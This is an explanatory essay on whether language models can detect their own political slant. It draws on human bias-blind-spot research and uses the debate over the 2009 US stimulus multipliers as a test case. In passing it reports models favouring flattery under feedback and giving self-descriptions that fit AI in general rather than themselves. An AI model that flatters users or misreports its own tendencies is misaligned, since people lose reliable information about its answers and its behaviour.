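# Whether AI systems can recognise their own slant on contested questions

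## What it means for a model to recognise its own slant

Many people use large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to read up on politics and economics, where the evidence is often in dispute. For several years researchers have measured whether the models' answers lean to one side. More recently, some have studied whether a model can detect such a lean in itself. Psychologists call the human version of this difficulty the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in other people's judgments than in one's own.

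A user might ask a model whether the 2009 US stimulus, the federal spending and tax cuts that Congress passed during the recession, worked. Economists still argue about its effects, but the model answers confidently that the package saved a great many jobs, that most studies agree on this, and that critics mainly object to the cost. The user then asks whether that answer was slanted. The model replies that, like all AI systems, it may reflect biases in its training data, but that it has tried to be balanced. This second answer is a self-report, which is text a model produces about its own behaviour or slant when someone asks. It sounds candid, but whether it is informative about the first answer depends on what counts as a slant.

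### Slant, error, values and prior beliefs

A slant is a systematic lean in one direction in how someone selects, weighs or describes evidence. In the stimulus answer, it might appear as a missing study, a harsher standard for one side's methods, or a choice of verbs, with one camp "finding" things and the other "claiming" them.

A slant is different from random error. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land in a tight cluster well off the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter all round it. If the user asked the model the stimulus question fifty times, the jobs figure would probably vary a little, and averaging the fifty answers would remove most of that variation but would not remove a slant.

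Some of the variation in a model's answers comes from how the request is worded and formatted, rather than from chance or a stable slant. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave a well-known political questionnaire to eight open models under 300 combinations of language, framing, instructions, answer format and other features of the request. Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the scores considerably. A user who sees one answer to one phrasing therefore has very little evidence of the model's slant.

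A systematic error counts as slant only if it favours one side of the dispute. In his book *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias more broadly, as a systematic departure from a norm, such as a referee's duty of impartiality. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects with the case of a basketball referee who always gets the same call wrong, but equally often for both teams. That referee is consistently incompetent but favours nobody. Similarly, a model that always confused nominal and inflation-adjusted dollars would not be slanted, provided the confusion helped neither side.

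Value judgments also need to be separated from slant in reading evidence. Whether the stimulus was worth the added debt depends partly on how much one cares about unemployment now against taxes later, so a model that answers "yes" has taken a position without necessarily misreading any study. A good deal of the research on political lean measures such positions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested models on 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, including one about free childcare for at least three days a week. They call the result a "stance" because people tend to hear "bias" as something that needs correcting. A model's stance on childcare may well go along with a slant in how it reads the economics of childcare, but showing this takes separate evidence.

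The hardest thing to tell apart from slant is a well-founded prior belief. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person learns from evidence, can be put in terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two economists read a new study with a ratio of 2 in favour of the claim that the stimulus raised employment substantially. One starts at 80 per cent (odds of 4 to 1) and ends at 89 per cent (8 to 1). The other starts at 20 per cent (1 to 4) and ends at 33 per cent (1 to 2). They are still far apart, though neither has slanted anything. A third economist also starts at 20 per cent but stays there after reading the study. That may be slant, or the economist may have noticed a flaw that makes the study worthless, in which case the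 right ratio was 1.

An observer cannot tell whether someone's reading of a study reflects bias or prior belief without knowing what the study really implied. Little and Nunnari (2025) make this point about political reasoning in people in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* They get around the problem by varying the order in which people receive information, since a rational reader should reach the same conclusion in either order. They assigned participants to argue for or against a ballot proposition. The "for" group was about 7 per cent more likely than the "against" group to say they would vote for it when participants learned their side after reading the evidence, and nearly 12 per cent more likely when they learned it beforehand. A prior belief cannot explain that difference, but it took a randomised experiment to find it, and nobody could have detected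 it from one participant's opinion.

### Questions without an answer key

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and which has no accepted answer to judge them against. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, give the minimum wage as an example. A market-oriented economist expects an increase to reduce hiring because labour costs more. One who favours government intervention expects employment to hold up because demand grows or workers are better matched to jobs. Both mechanisms are coherent, and the disagreement is over which has the larger effect. The effect of the 2009 American stimulus is even harder to settle, because a firm answer would require knowing how the economy would have done without it.

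*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) contrasts bias with hallucination, the invention of false facts. A user can discover that a citation doesn't exist by looking it up, but can't detect a slant that way. Kahneman and colleagues make the same point with a target seen from the back, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. A viewer can tell which teams' shots are scattered, but not which of two tight clusters is on centre. Similarly, fifty answers about stimulus that all agree might all be good, or might all share the same slant.

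This makes slant hard to prove or disprove. A model that replies "no, that is simply where the evidence points" could be right, and its critic may be the slanted one. Researchers can still compare cases. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points to an advantage of studying models rather than people. Nobody can establish whether a given human decision was biased, but an experimenter can rerun a model on the identical case with only the suspect information removed, and measure the direction and size of the change. This works well when the suspect information is in the request, such as a remark about the user's politics. A lean that the model acquired in training can't be removed this way because it isn't in the request.

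### Four levels of recognition

"Recognising" a slant can mean at least four things:

1. Admitting bias in general terms. The model writes that AI systems, itself included, may be biased.
2. Predicting the direction and size of the slant on a given question. The model writes, for instance, that its account of the stimulus will put the employment effect higher than a panel of economists would, and by roughly how much.
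3. Spotting the slant in its own text. Given its earlier answer, the model picks out the sentence that disposes of the critics in half a line.
4. Correcting it. The model produces a new answer, and an outside measurement finds the lean gone and not merely turned round.

Research on people suggests why the middle two matter. Petty, Wegener and White (1998) argue in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* that people can correct a bias only if they look for one, identify a possible source, form a theory of its direction and size, and are willing and able to adjust. In their first experiment, 120 students read a speech in favour of compulsory final-year exams by a speaker who had either praised or insulted their university. Without further instruction, students liked the proposal better from the likeable speaker (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardised scale). When the experimenters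 told them not to let their view of the speaker influence them, the order slightly reversed (−0.07 against 0.23). A second experiment included students who had thought hard about the speech and whom the speaker's likeability had not swayed. Given the same instruction, such students found the disliked speaker more persuasive, because correcting for a bias they did not have introduced one. A model told only to "remove any bias" from its stimulus answer runs the same risk if it cannot tell which way the answer leaned.

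People can also get stuck at the first level in good faith. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) describes a law firm partner who takes an instant dislike to a young Black candidate, argues against hiring him, and later wonders whether his race influenced her. She cannot tell from this suspicion whether she was biased or how far to adjust.

Admitting bias in general terms is even easier for a model than for her, because its training text is full of articles about biased AI, and a sentence from any of them will serve as a reply. If a slanted model and an even-handed one are equally likely to write "I may reflect biases in my training data", the likelihood ratio in the odds formula is 1, and the user's estimate of whether the model is slanted should not change. The sentence also doesn't give the direction of the bias, so no measurement could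 show it to be wrong. A prediction that the answer overstates the employment effect could turn out false, so the user learns something if it turns out true.

### How training could introduce a slant

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they split an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the program predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct tokens more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with example conversations to imitate and then with feedback on which of several answers is better. The feedback may come from people or from an AI system that judges answers against a written set of principles, often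 called a constitution. Developers commonly train a second program, a reward model, to predict these preferences and score answers at scale.

Pretraining can produce a slant even when the model learns correctly. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that a model which tracks its sample of text accurately will reproduce any skew in that sample, because it cannot check where the text came from. Ceron and colleagues examined the training data of three open models and found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in the pretraining collections by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The post-training data for OLMo 3, the only one of the three with all its stages open to inspection, held less political material, but that material was more lopsided, at about 6.3 to one in the example conversations and 4.5 to one in the preference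 data. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and the stances of the models correlated at 0.88 on average.

That correlation is strong but covers a small number of issues, and Ceron and colleagues state that it does not establish cause. A count of left-leaning documents also shows which side the text supports, but not whether it uses evidence badly.

There is firmer evidence that feedback can shift a model's slant. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared reward scores on paired left- and right-leaning statements and found that open-source reward models scored the left-leaning ones higher. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) scored candidate answers on many behaviours, including arguing liberal positions and arguing conservative ones. They raised the reward for one of these two behaviours, lowered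 it for the other, and trained three open models on the answers with the highest resulting reward. All three models moved in the rewarded direction, including on political topics left out of the training. So a model could in principle pick up a slant on fiscal policy from feedback about a different topic.

In the same experiments, Gemma 3, a Google model, ranked answers under a constitution that discourages flattering the user, but the reward fitted to its rankings still favoured flattery. A developer's written principles are therefore a poor guide to what the model has learned.

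The evidence on tuning is mixed. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training changes a model's score on that test, but the political content of the training data made no distinct difference. The test itself may be part of the reason. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) rejects it as a scientific instrument and found that it exaggerates the lean of some models. The paper's own survey-based measure, applied to 88,110 responses from 11 models, still placed instruction-tuned models generally further left. Gaebler and colleagues showed that feedback can shift a model's lean, but how much of any commercial model's lean came from feedback is unknown.

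Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text token by token, like the rest of its output, and because later tokens depend on earlier ones, the reasoning can change the answer. The text is not a direct record of the computation inside the network. A slant can also enter through the reasoning, for example through which stimulus studies the model mentions.

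### Knowing about AI systems and knowing about this one

Neither pretraining nor preference tuning gives a model a record of how it in particular behaves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) observe that neither stage rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies, while the pretraining text includes plenty about how AI assistants behave. This would fit their main finding, across nine behavioural tests, that models' descriptions of themselves mostly describe AI assistants in general.

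A model can know how AI systems tend to behave without knowing how it behaves itself. If most models lean towards government intervention, a model that predicts this lean in its own answer about stimulus will usually be right, but so would anyone who had read the research. The informative cases are the models that depart from the pattern. Lee and colleagues tested 20 models on contested economic findings, and 17 were more accurate when the published result matched what a supporter of intervention would expect. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, went slightly the other way, by 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points. If Opus 4.6 had described itself by repeating what researchers usually find about language models, it would have named the wrong direction.

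## How the bias blind spot is measured in people

Psychologists usually measure the bias blind spot by describing a bias, then asking people to rate how much they show it themselves and how much the average person does. The blind-spot score is the second rating minus the first. Someone who gives themselves a 4 for following the crowd and the average person a 6 scores 2. A positive score means that the person claims to be less biased than average, but the questionnaire doesn't test whether the claim is true.

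### The founding studies

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) introduced the term and reported the first studies. In the first, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, including the self-serving bias (taking credit for success while blaming circumstances for failure) and the tendency to see the media as hostile to one's own side. The descriptions used neutral words such as "effect" and "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75, and the gap appeared for all eight biases.

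Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so a year later 30 students from the same course compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 0.80 (5.05 against 5.85) and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. This gap is harder to attribute to a real difference in reasoning, because if everyone in a class rates accurately on the same scale, the average self-rating must equal the average rating of the typical classmate. The students therefore underrated their own bias or overrated that of their classmates.

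But they rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish tasks sooner than one does), although that difference could have been due to chance. People tend to notice these failings in themselves. In a third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport compared themselves with other travellers on a wider set of biases. They claimed an advantage of 0.53 of a scale point on biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and almost none (0.04) on biases that people do notice. However, they also claimed an advantage on the more embarrassing biases, which were mostly the same ones that people seldom notice. The survey therefore couldn't show whether the travellers failed to see these biases in themselves or were unwilling to admit them.

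The next study tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. First, 91 Stanford students rated themselves against their peers on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 admitted they had rated themselves too highly. The other 60 stood by their ratings or thought they had been too modest. Pronin and colleagues reckon that if "average" means the middle student, at most 46 of the 79 could have been right. At least 33 were therefore wrong, and since only 19 admitted it, at least 14 were wrong and denied it, though there is no way to tell which students these were.

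In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of "social intelligence". The experimenters told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score rated the test as more valid than their partner did, with averages of 4.53 and 2.13 on a seven-point scale. The students in these pairs then saw both sets of answers and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. They rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. When the experimenters asked about a "self-protective tendency" instead, the gap was smaller (4.07 for their partner and 3.67 for themselves) and could have been due to chance.

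This is better evidence than the surveys because the scores were random, which gives a measured difference in judgment for participants to recognise or miss. But a student with good reason to think themselves socially adept could reasonably doubt a test that gave them a bad score, so some of the difference in opinions may come from prior beliefs and not from bias. The blind spot also appeared mainly in students with good scores, who saw far more influence on their partner than on themselves (5.00 against 3.67). Those with bad scores saw about the same amount in both (3.60 against 3.40). And no participant judged a partner who had received the same score and given the same opinion, so some may have been reacting to a partner who seemed to be criticising the test out of disappointment.

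### A scale for individuals

*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) turned the two ratings into a standard scale. It has 14 items, each describing a bias such as the halo effect (thinking better of attractive people than they deserve) or confirmation bias. Respondents rate themselves and the average American on each from 1 to 7, and their score is the average of the 14 differences. Scores are fairly stable. When 83 people retook the scale after eight days, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80.

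The best-known result comes from 661 US residents recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Their average score was 1.48, and 85.2 per cent scored reliably above zero by a lenient statistical standard. Only one person scored reliably below zero.

The 85 per cent figure shows how widespread the claim is, but not how many people are mistaken. At most half of any group can be less biased than its median member, so at least 35 per cent of these people would have to be wrong if they were comparing themselves with the median of their own group. But they were comparing themselves with the average American, who may differ from people who take online surveys. "Average" can also refer to the mean, and more than half of a group can be less biased than its mean. Suppose that an attractive photograph adds 5 points to the marks that nine people give a job applicant, and 55 points to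 the marks that a tenth person gives. The mean is 10 points, so nine of the ten people are less biased than average.

Scopelliti and colleagues also examined what correlates with a high score. One of the stronger correlations was with the personality trait of openness to experience (0.33). People with high scores did slightly worse on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong (−0.23). Scores were not significantly related to any of six tests of decision-making skill, such as ignoring money already spent. People with more education had somewhat lower scores.

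High scorers also took less advice. In one experiment, 178 people guessed the weights of 30 household objects, saw what they believed was another participant's guess, and could then revise their own. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People one standard deviation below the average blind-spot score gave advice a weight of 0.223, compared with 0.164 for people one standard deviation above it. The difference is modest, and giving advice less weight is a mistake only for people whose own guesses are no better than the advice.

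### Why people claim to be less biased

The gap between the two ratings is one of the more dependable findings in this field, though its cause is less clear. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated effects from the 2002 paper in a series of preregistered experiments. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the gap for every bias they tested, in two experiments with 1,057 people in total. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, a later review, reports that the blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures, and occurs in medicine, law and investing.

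One explanation is the introspection illusion, in which people search their own thoughts for bias and treat finding none as good evidence that they are unbiased. For example, people who wonder whether a speaker's looks affected them search their thoughts, find no memory of that influence, and conclude that there was none. They can't search anyone else's thoughts, so they judge others by their behaviour. Searching one's thoughts is a poor test because much of the process that produces a judgment is unconscious. A related idea is naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are, which makes other people's disagreement look like a sign of their bias. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, trace the blind spot partly to this experience of disagreement, but allow that it may also serve people's self-regard.

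*Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) tested the introspection account by asking people how they had reached their ratings. Participants said that they relied more on introspection when judging themselves, and more on how people generally behave when judging others. In another experiment, participants recorded themselves thinking aloud while deciding whether bias had affected one of their answers. They concluded that it probably had not, but observers who heard the recordings were not persuaded.

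Mandel and colleagues repeated the question about strategies with 404 people and found a much weaker result. Participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection even when judging themselves (4.67 against 4.38 on a seven-point scale). The difference was larger when they judged others (4.80 against 4.35), as the theory predicts. But people who relied more on introspection for themselves than for others had only slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.11, or about 1 per cent of the variation in scores).

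Neither study is conclusive, partly because both rely on people's own accounts of how they reached a judgment, which the theory gives reason to distrust. The options also omitted participants' own past behaviour, since the "behaviour" option covered only whether they had considered how people in general behave. Someone could therefore rate themselves without either looking inward or considering their own past actions.

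Self-esteem could also contribute to the blind spot, since admitting bias is unflattering, but its part seems small. In the work of Scopelliti and colleagues, blind-spot scores correlated at 0.15 with self-esteem and hardly at all with narcissism (0.04) or a general sense of superiority (−0.02). They correlated somewhat more strongly, at about 0.25, with claiming to know about things that don't exist. A further experiment asked 156 people to compare their abilities with other people's. Those with high blind-spot scores rated themselves higher than other participants did at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, but lower at hard ones, such as juggling. Someone who mainly wanted to look good would have claimed to be better at both. The pattern fits people who judge their own performance without considering that almost everyone can use a mouse and few can juggle.

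Mandel and colleagues propose that the questionnaire itself produces much of the gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average person. An item typically begins by telling participants that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people. Participants who then rate the average person as prone to it are largely repeating what they were just told, but the same information is much weaker evidence about any one individual. In the first experiment, 74.4 per cent of participants rated the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale, but only 49.6 per cent rated themselves above it. Self-ratings also varied more from person to person than ratings of the average respondent.

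Both findings fit this account, but they would also appear if the blind spot were a real failure of self-knowledge. People who believed they were less biased than others would produce the first finding. The second would be expected anyway, because each participant rates a different self but all of them rate the same average person. A better test would vary the description and see whether the gap changes. After their first survey, Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" to put less pressure on participants to call their peers biased. The gap shrank but remained. However, they had changed the comparison group at the same time, so nobody knows how much of the drop came from the wording.

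In their first survey, the students also rated one of their parents, and gave the parent about the same marks as themselves on seven of the eight biases. The researchers attributed this to reluctance to claim superiority over a family member. Mandel and colleagues think that a general statement about people influences judgments less when the participant knows the person well. Under either explanation, the size of a blind spot depends on whom people compare themselves with.

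### Whether a high score means blindness

Two imaginary respondents, Ruth and Daniel, show why the score needs an outside check. Each will mark many job applications, some with a photograph of an attractive applicant. A computer assigns the photographs at random, so any systematic difference in marks comes from the photograph. Beforehand, both predict that an attractive photograph will raise the marks the average person gives by 10 points and the marks they themselves give by 4, so both have a blind-spot score of 6. A large group of other people has already done the exercise, and the average effect was 10 points.

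| | Prediction for the average person | Prediction for self | Blind-spot score | Measured effect on own marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Daniel | 10 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

Ruth is less biased than average and correctly predicts by how much. Daniel is more biased than average and underestimates his own bias by 10 points. The usual score doesn't distinguish between them because it uses only their predictions.

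A score can also mislead in other ways. If the measured average had been 4 points instead of 10, Ruth would still have scored 6, but she would have been exactly right about herself and wrong only about other people. If Daniel had predicted 10 points both for himself and for the average person, he would have scored zero while still understating his own bias by 4 points.

Some researchers have seriously considered whether high scorers are more like Ruth. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) studied blind spots about classic reasoning biases, such as judging a decision by how it turned out, and found that people who did better on measures of thinking ability and style had slightly larger blind spots. The New Yorker reported this as evidence that clever people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the paper did not say this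 and that it described most reasoning biases as less common among people of higher ability. Able people who claim to be less biased might therefore be right, but West and colleagues also tested their participants for the biases themselves, and the results were generally unrelated to blind-spot scores.

Measures of general ability can't replace such tests, especially on political questions. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) review research on myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for one's own opinions, and conclude that it has very little relation to intelligence. An economist's intelligence is therefore almost no evidence that they read the research on economic stimulus fairly.

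The second experiment by Mandel and colleagues paired six blind-spot items with tests of the same six biases. People with higher ability again had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20), but smaller measured biases did not explain the link. For five of the six biases, the blind-spot score had no detectable relation to the bias itself. The exception was the halo effect, where people who claimed to be less biased were somewhat less biased. However, each participant saw only one version of each problem, and the researchers inferred the bias by comparing groups who had seen different versions. This method measures each person's bias only roughly, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest amount of self-knowledge.

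The same experiments show why a difference between two ratings is hard to interpret. People with higher ability had larger blind spots in both experiments, in the first because they rated themselves as less biased and in the second because they rated everyone else as more biased. The combined score was almost identical in both, and Mandel and colleagues recommend that researchers analyse the two ratings separately.

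Scopelliti and colleagues randomly assigned 297 people to read either a short training article about the fundamental attribution error or an unrelated article. People make this error when they attribute someone's behaviour to character even though the situation explains it, for example by assuming that a nervous first-time bungee jumper is an anxious person. All the participants then answered nine questions designed to elicit the error. The training article reduced errors among people with blind-spot scores below 2.55 but had no reliable effect above that score. The researchers concluded that a large blind spot may hinder improvement.

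Their own regression results suggest a simpler explanation: people with low blind-spot scores improved more because they had more errors to correct. Among untrained people, each extra point of blind-spot score was associated with about 14 per cent fewer errors, while trained people made about the same number of errors whatever their score. As a group, then, people who claimed to be less biased than average were partly right about this bias.

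Scopelliti and colleagues mention a separate training programme, aimed at the blind spot itself, that gave people scenarios, critical feedback and instruction, and reduced their blind spots by as much as 39 per cent. But a lower score shows greater self-knowledge only if people's ratings have also become more accurate. If Daniel and Ruth both learned to expect more bias in themselves, Daniel's self-rating would become more accurate and Ruth's less accurate. Training a model to sound humble could likewise lower its score without making its ratings more accurate.

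### What a test on a machine needs

Testing a language model for this bias first requires measuring its slant separately, on the same questions and in the same units as its prediction. If every member of a group claims to be less biased than the group's average member, somebody must be wrong, but a single model that makes this claim may be right, so a group comparison can't replace the separate measurement. The measurement also has to cover enough answers to be reliable for that model, which is easier than with people because a model can answer thousands of questions.

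The test also needs a stated comparison target. "Less biased than average" could mean less biased than other models, the typical newspaper reader or a panel of economists, and the true answer may differ for each. Researchers have to measure the target's slant as well, or they can't tell whether a model underestimates its own slant or overestimates the target's. They should ask about the model and the target in separate conversations with matching wording, and avoid opening with the statement that AI systems are often biased, because the model may only repeat it, as Mandel and colleagues suspect people do.

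Finally, researchers need to find out what a model's report of its own slant depends on. The work of Pronin and Kugler suggests that simply asking the model is a poor way to do this, but researchers can vary the evidence it sees. Suppose a model says that its answers on stimulus spending lean towards the government's side. Researchers could show it a set of answers with the opposite lean, labelled as its own, and ask again. If the report changes to match, it depends on the answers the model was shown, and another reader with the same transcripts might have written it. If the report stays the same, it may come from general knowledge about AI systems or from some information about the model's own workings, and researchers would need further controls to tell which.

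## Choosing a test question: what the 2009 US stimulus achieved

A test of whether a model recognises its own slant needs a question on which a slant is possible and hard to notice. One suitable kind of question is how a whole economy would have performed without a particular policy. To find out whether a job-search programme helps unemployed people, researchers can compare participants with similar non-participants. A national stimulus leaves no such comparison group, as Page (2009) points out in *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment*, an analysis for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with economic estimates.

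The answer also matters politically. *Did the States Pocket the Obama-Stimulus Money?* (Marglin and Spiegler, 2014) compares the 2009 stimulus to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot. Democrats credited the package with keeping the economy going, Republicans called it a waste that only added to the debt, and economists tended to divide the same way. There is also evidence that economists' backgrounds predict the size of the effects they report. But distinguished economists have published detailed work on both sides, so a model asked about the stimulus has to weigh real evidence, which it can do badly.

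### How the same data can confirm opposite views

Taylor (2011) uses two simple models in *An Empirical Analysis of the Revival of Fiscal Activism in the 2000s* to explain why the argument continues. In these models, Y is the change in output, S is the size of the stimulus, and Z is a shock from the rest of the economy that nobody can observe directly.

Model A: Y = aS + Z, with a = 1.5

Model B: Y = Z

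In model A, each unit of stimulus adds 1.5 units of output. In model B, stimulus has no effect. Suppose the government enacts a stimulus of 2 units and output then falls by 1 unit. An economist who uses model A reasons that the stimulus added 3 units, so the shock to the economy must have been −4, and output would have fallen four times as far without the stimulus. An economist who uses model B infers a shock of −1 and concludes that the stimulus achieved nothing. Both models fit the data, and both economists think events have proved them right.

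By Bayes' rule, the fall in output favours model A only if a shock of −4 was more likely than a shock of −1. If the two were equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither economist has learned anything about stimulus. To choose between the models, they need separate evidence about the shock.

Similarly, output in the spring and summer of 2009 was below the CBO's projections, and Page attributed this to a weaker underlying economy rather than a weaker effect of the stimulus. An economist who uses model A would say the same. This explanation may well be correct, since output fell at an annual rate of 6.4 per cent in the first quarter, before much of the money had been paid out. That fall is independent evidence of a severe shock, but it doesn't show how long the shock would have lasted without the stimulus.

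### The official estimates

Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, usually called the Recovery Act, in February 2009. It combined tax cuts, benefits such as extended unemployment insurance, grants to states, and direct federal spending. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first put the cost at $787 billion, then raised its estimate to nearly $840 billion in its report covering 2014.

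The CBO's estimates depend on fiscal multipliers. A fiscal multiplier is the change in national output per dollar of government spending or tax cuts, so a multiplier of 1.5 means a dollar of spending raises output by $1.50. Page assigned a low and a high multiplier to each major part of the Act (1.0 and 2.5 for federal purchases, for example, but 0 and 0.4 for some corporate tax breaks) and applied them to the amounts involved. The resulting estimates were that output in the third quarter of 2009 was 1.2 to 3.2 per cent higher than without the law, and that 600,000 to 1.6 million more people had jobs.

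Page chose the ranges to cover most economists' views. The result therefore summarises economists' beliefs about multipliers, applied to the Act's spending, and the economy's performance in 2009 had almost no influence on it. The estimate changed when the range of views changed. In November 2011 the CBO halved the lowest value of one component of its multipliers, from 1.0 to 0.5, to include the views of economists who find multipliers below one. The CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* (2012) then gave a range of 0.6 to 2.4 per cent for the same quarter of 2009.

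The Council of Economic Advisers (2010), in *The Economic Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009*, put output about 2 per cent higher at the end of 2009 and employment 1.5 to 2 million higher. The Council advises the president, so it was assessing its own administration's policy. It used multipliers for one set of estimates. For another, it projected output from its past behaviour up to the first quarter of 2009 and compared this projection with later growth, at annual rates:

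| Quarter of 2009 | Projected growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Second | −3.3% | −0.7% |
| Third | −0.5% | 2.2% |
| Fourth | 1.3% | 4.0% (private forecasters' estimate) |

Over the three quarters, these gaps add up to about 2 per cent of output. However, they also include the effects of everything else that changed after March 2009, such as the government's plan to stabilise the banks and the Federal Reserve's bond purchases. The Council acknowledged this, but noted that tight credit was also holding the economy back, so the gaps could understate the Act's effect as easily as overstate it.

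### The critics and their critics

Taylor objects that economists who use the same model to predict a stimulus's effect and then to evaluate it will get their prediction back. Before the Act took effect, one team forecast multipliers of around 1.5, and another, which included Taylor, forecast an average of 0.5. Running either model again could not show which forecast was right.

Taylor instead tracked where the money went. Federal purchases under the Act peaked at 0.21 per cent of output, and federal infrastructure spending at 0.05 per cent, so even a large multiplier would have added little to output. States received much larger sums, but their purchases hardly changed and their borrowing fell, which suggested that they had saved the grants. Households seemed to have saved their share too, since consumption rose by about 13 cents for each dollar of temporary stimulus payments, compared with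 85 cents for each dollar of other income.

The estimate of 13 cents is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is imprecise. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −18 to 43 cents, so the data are compatible with households having spent nothing extra or two-fifths of the money.

Marglin and Spiegler accept Taylor's criticism of the CBO but argue that Taylor also relies on an unobserved counterfactual. Flat state spending shows that the grants failed only if states would have spent as much without them. If states would otherwise have made deep cuts, flat spending would suggest that the grants worked. Nearly all the state budget officers Marglin and Spiegler interviewed said that their states could not have avoided cuts.

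They also compared the 50 states with one another. Each extra dollar of grants was associated with about 66 cents of extra spending and a 34-cent improvement in the state's finances. But in their own version of Taylor's national analysis, states appeared to save about 75 cents of each dollar. They think this result could come from a statistical problem with data that change slowly from year to year. Neither of their main pieces of evidence is decisive, because a state's economic condition probably affected how much it received, and budget officers had reason to speak well of money that had made their jobs easier.

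Part of the dispute is about accounting. Taylor looked for a rise in states' purchases. But the US national accounts treat Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, as a transfer to individuals, although the states pay the doctors and hospitals. A state that used its grant to keep paying for Medicaid patients' operations would therefore show no increase in purchases.

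### What later research found about multipliers

The 2009 stimulus led to much new research on multipliers. Ramey's *Ten Years After the Financial Crisis* (2019) reviewed it and concluded that most multipliers for government purchases lie between 0.6 and 1. A multiplier in this range means that government spending raises output by no more than the amount spent, because it displaces some private activity or adds none.

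Some of the wider variation in published figures comes only from how economists calculate the multiplier. Suppose the government spends an extra $1 billion in one quarter and $3 billion in the next, and output rises by $1 billion and then by $2 billion. Dividing the largest rise in output by the initial spending gives a multiplier of 2. Dividing the total rise in output by total spending gives 0.75. Many economists used to use the first method, but Ramey recommends the second because it counts all the spending. With one set of historical data, Ramey got a multiplier as high as 2.2 using the first method, but below 0.8 using the second method and a better way of converting percentages into dollars.

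Estimates of the Recovery Act's multiplier depend heavily on the type of study. Simulations of the national economy mostly give multipliers below 1, while comparisons between states give much higher ones. Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers*, reviewed studies of the second kind, reanalysed the Recovery Act, and settled on a regional multiplier of 1.8.

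A regional multiplier measures how much more a state's output grows when that state receives more money than others, so it misses effects that all states share. If people everywhere spend less because they expect higher federal taxes, output falls in every state but the differences between states stay the same, and the regional multiplier overstates the national one. It can also understate the national multiplier, for example when workers in one state spend their new wages on cars built in another. Economists need a theory of the national economy to derive the national multiplier from the regional one, and they disagree about the result.

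Chodorow-Reich argues that, under certain conditions, the national multiplier is at least roughly as large as the regional one when the central bank does not respond to the stimulus, which implies a national multiplier of 1.7 or above. Dupor, Karabarbounis and colleagues also find a larger national effect in *Regional Consumption Responses and the Aggregate Fiscal Multiplier*. They estimate that each dollar of government spending in a county raised local spending on everyday goods by 29 cents and on cars by 9 cents. In their model, the national effect on consumption is twice the local effect when interest rates are close to zero, because trade carries the extra demand to other regions.

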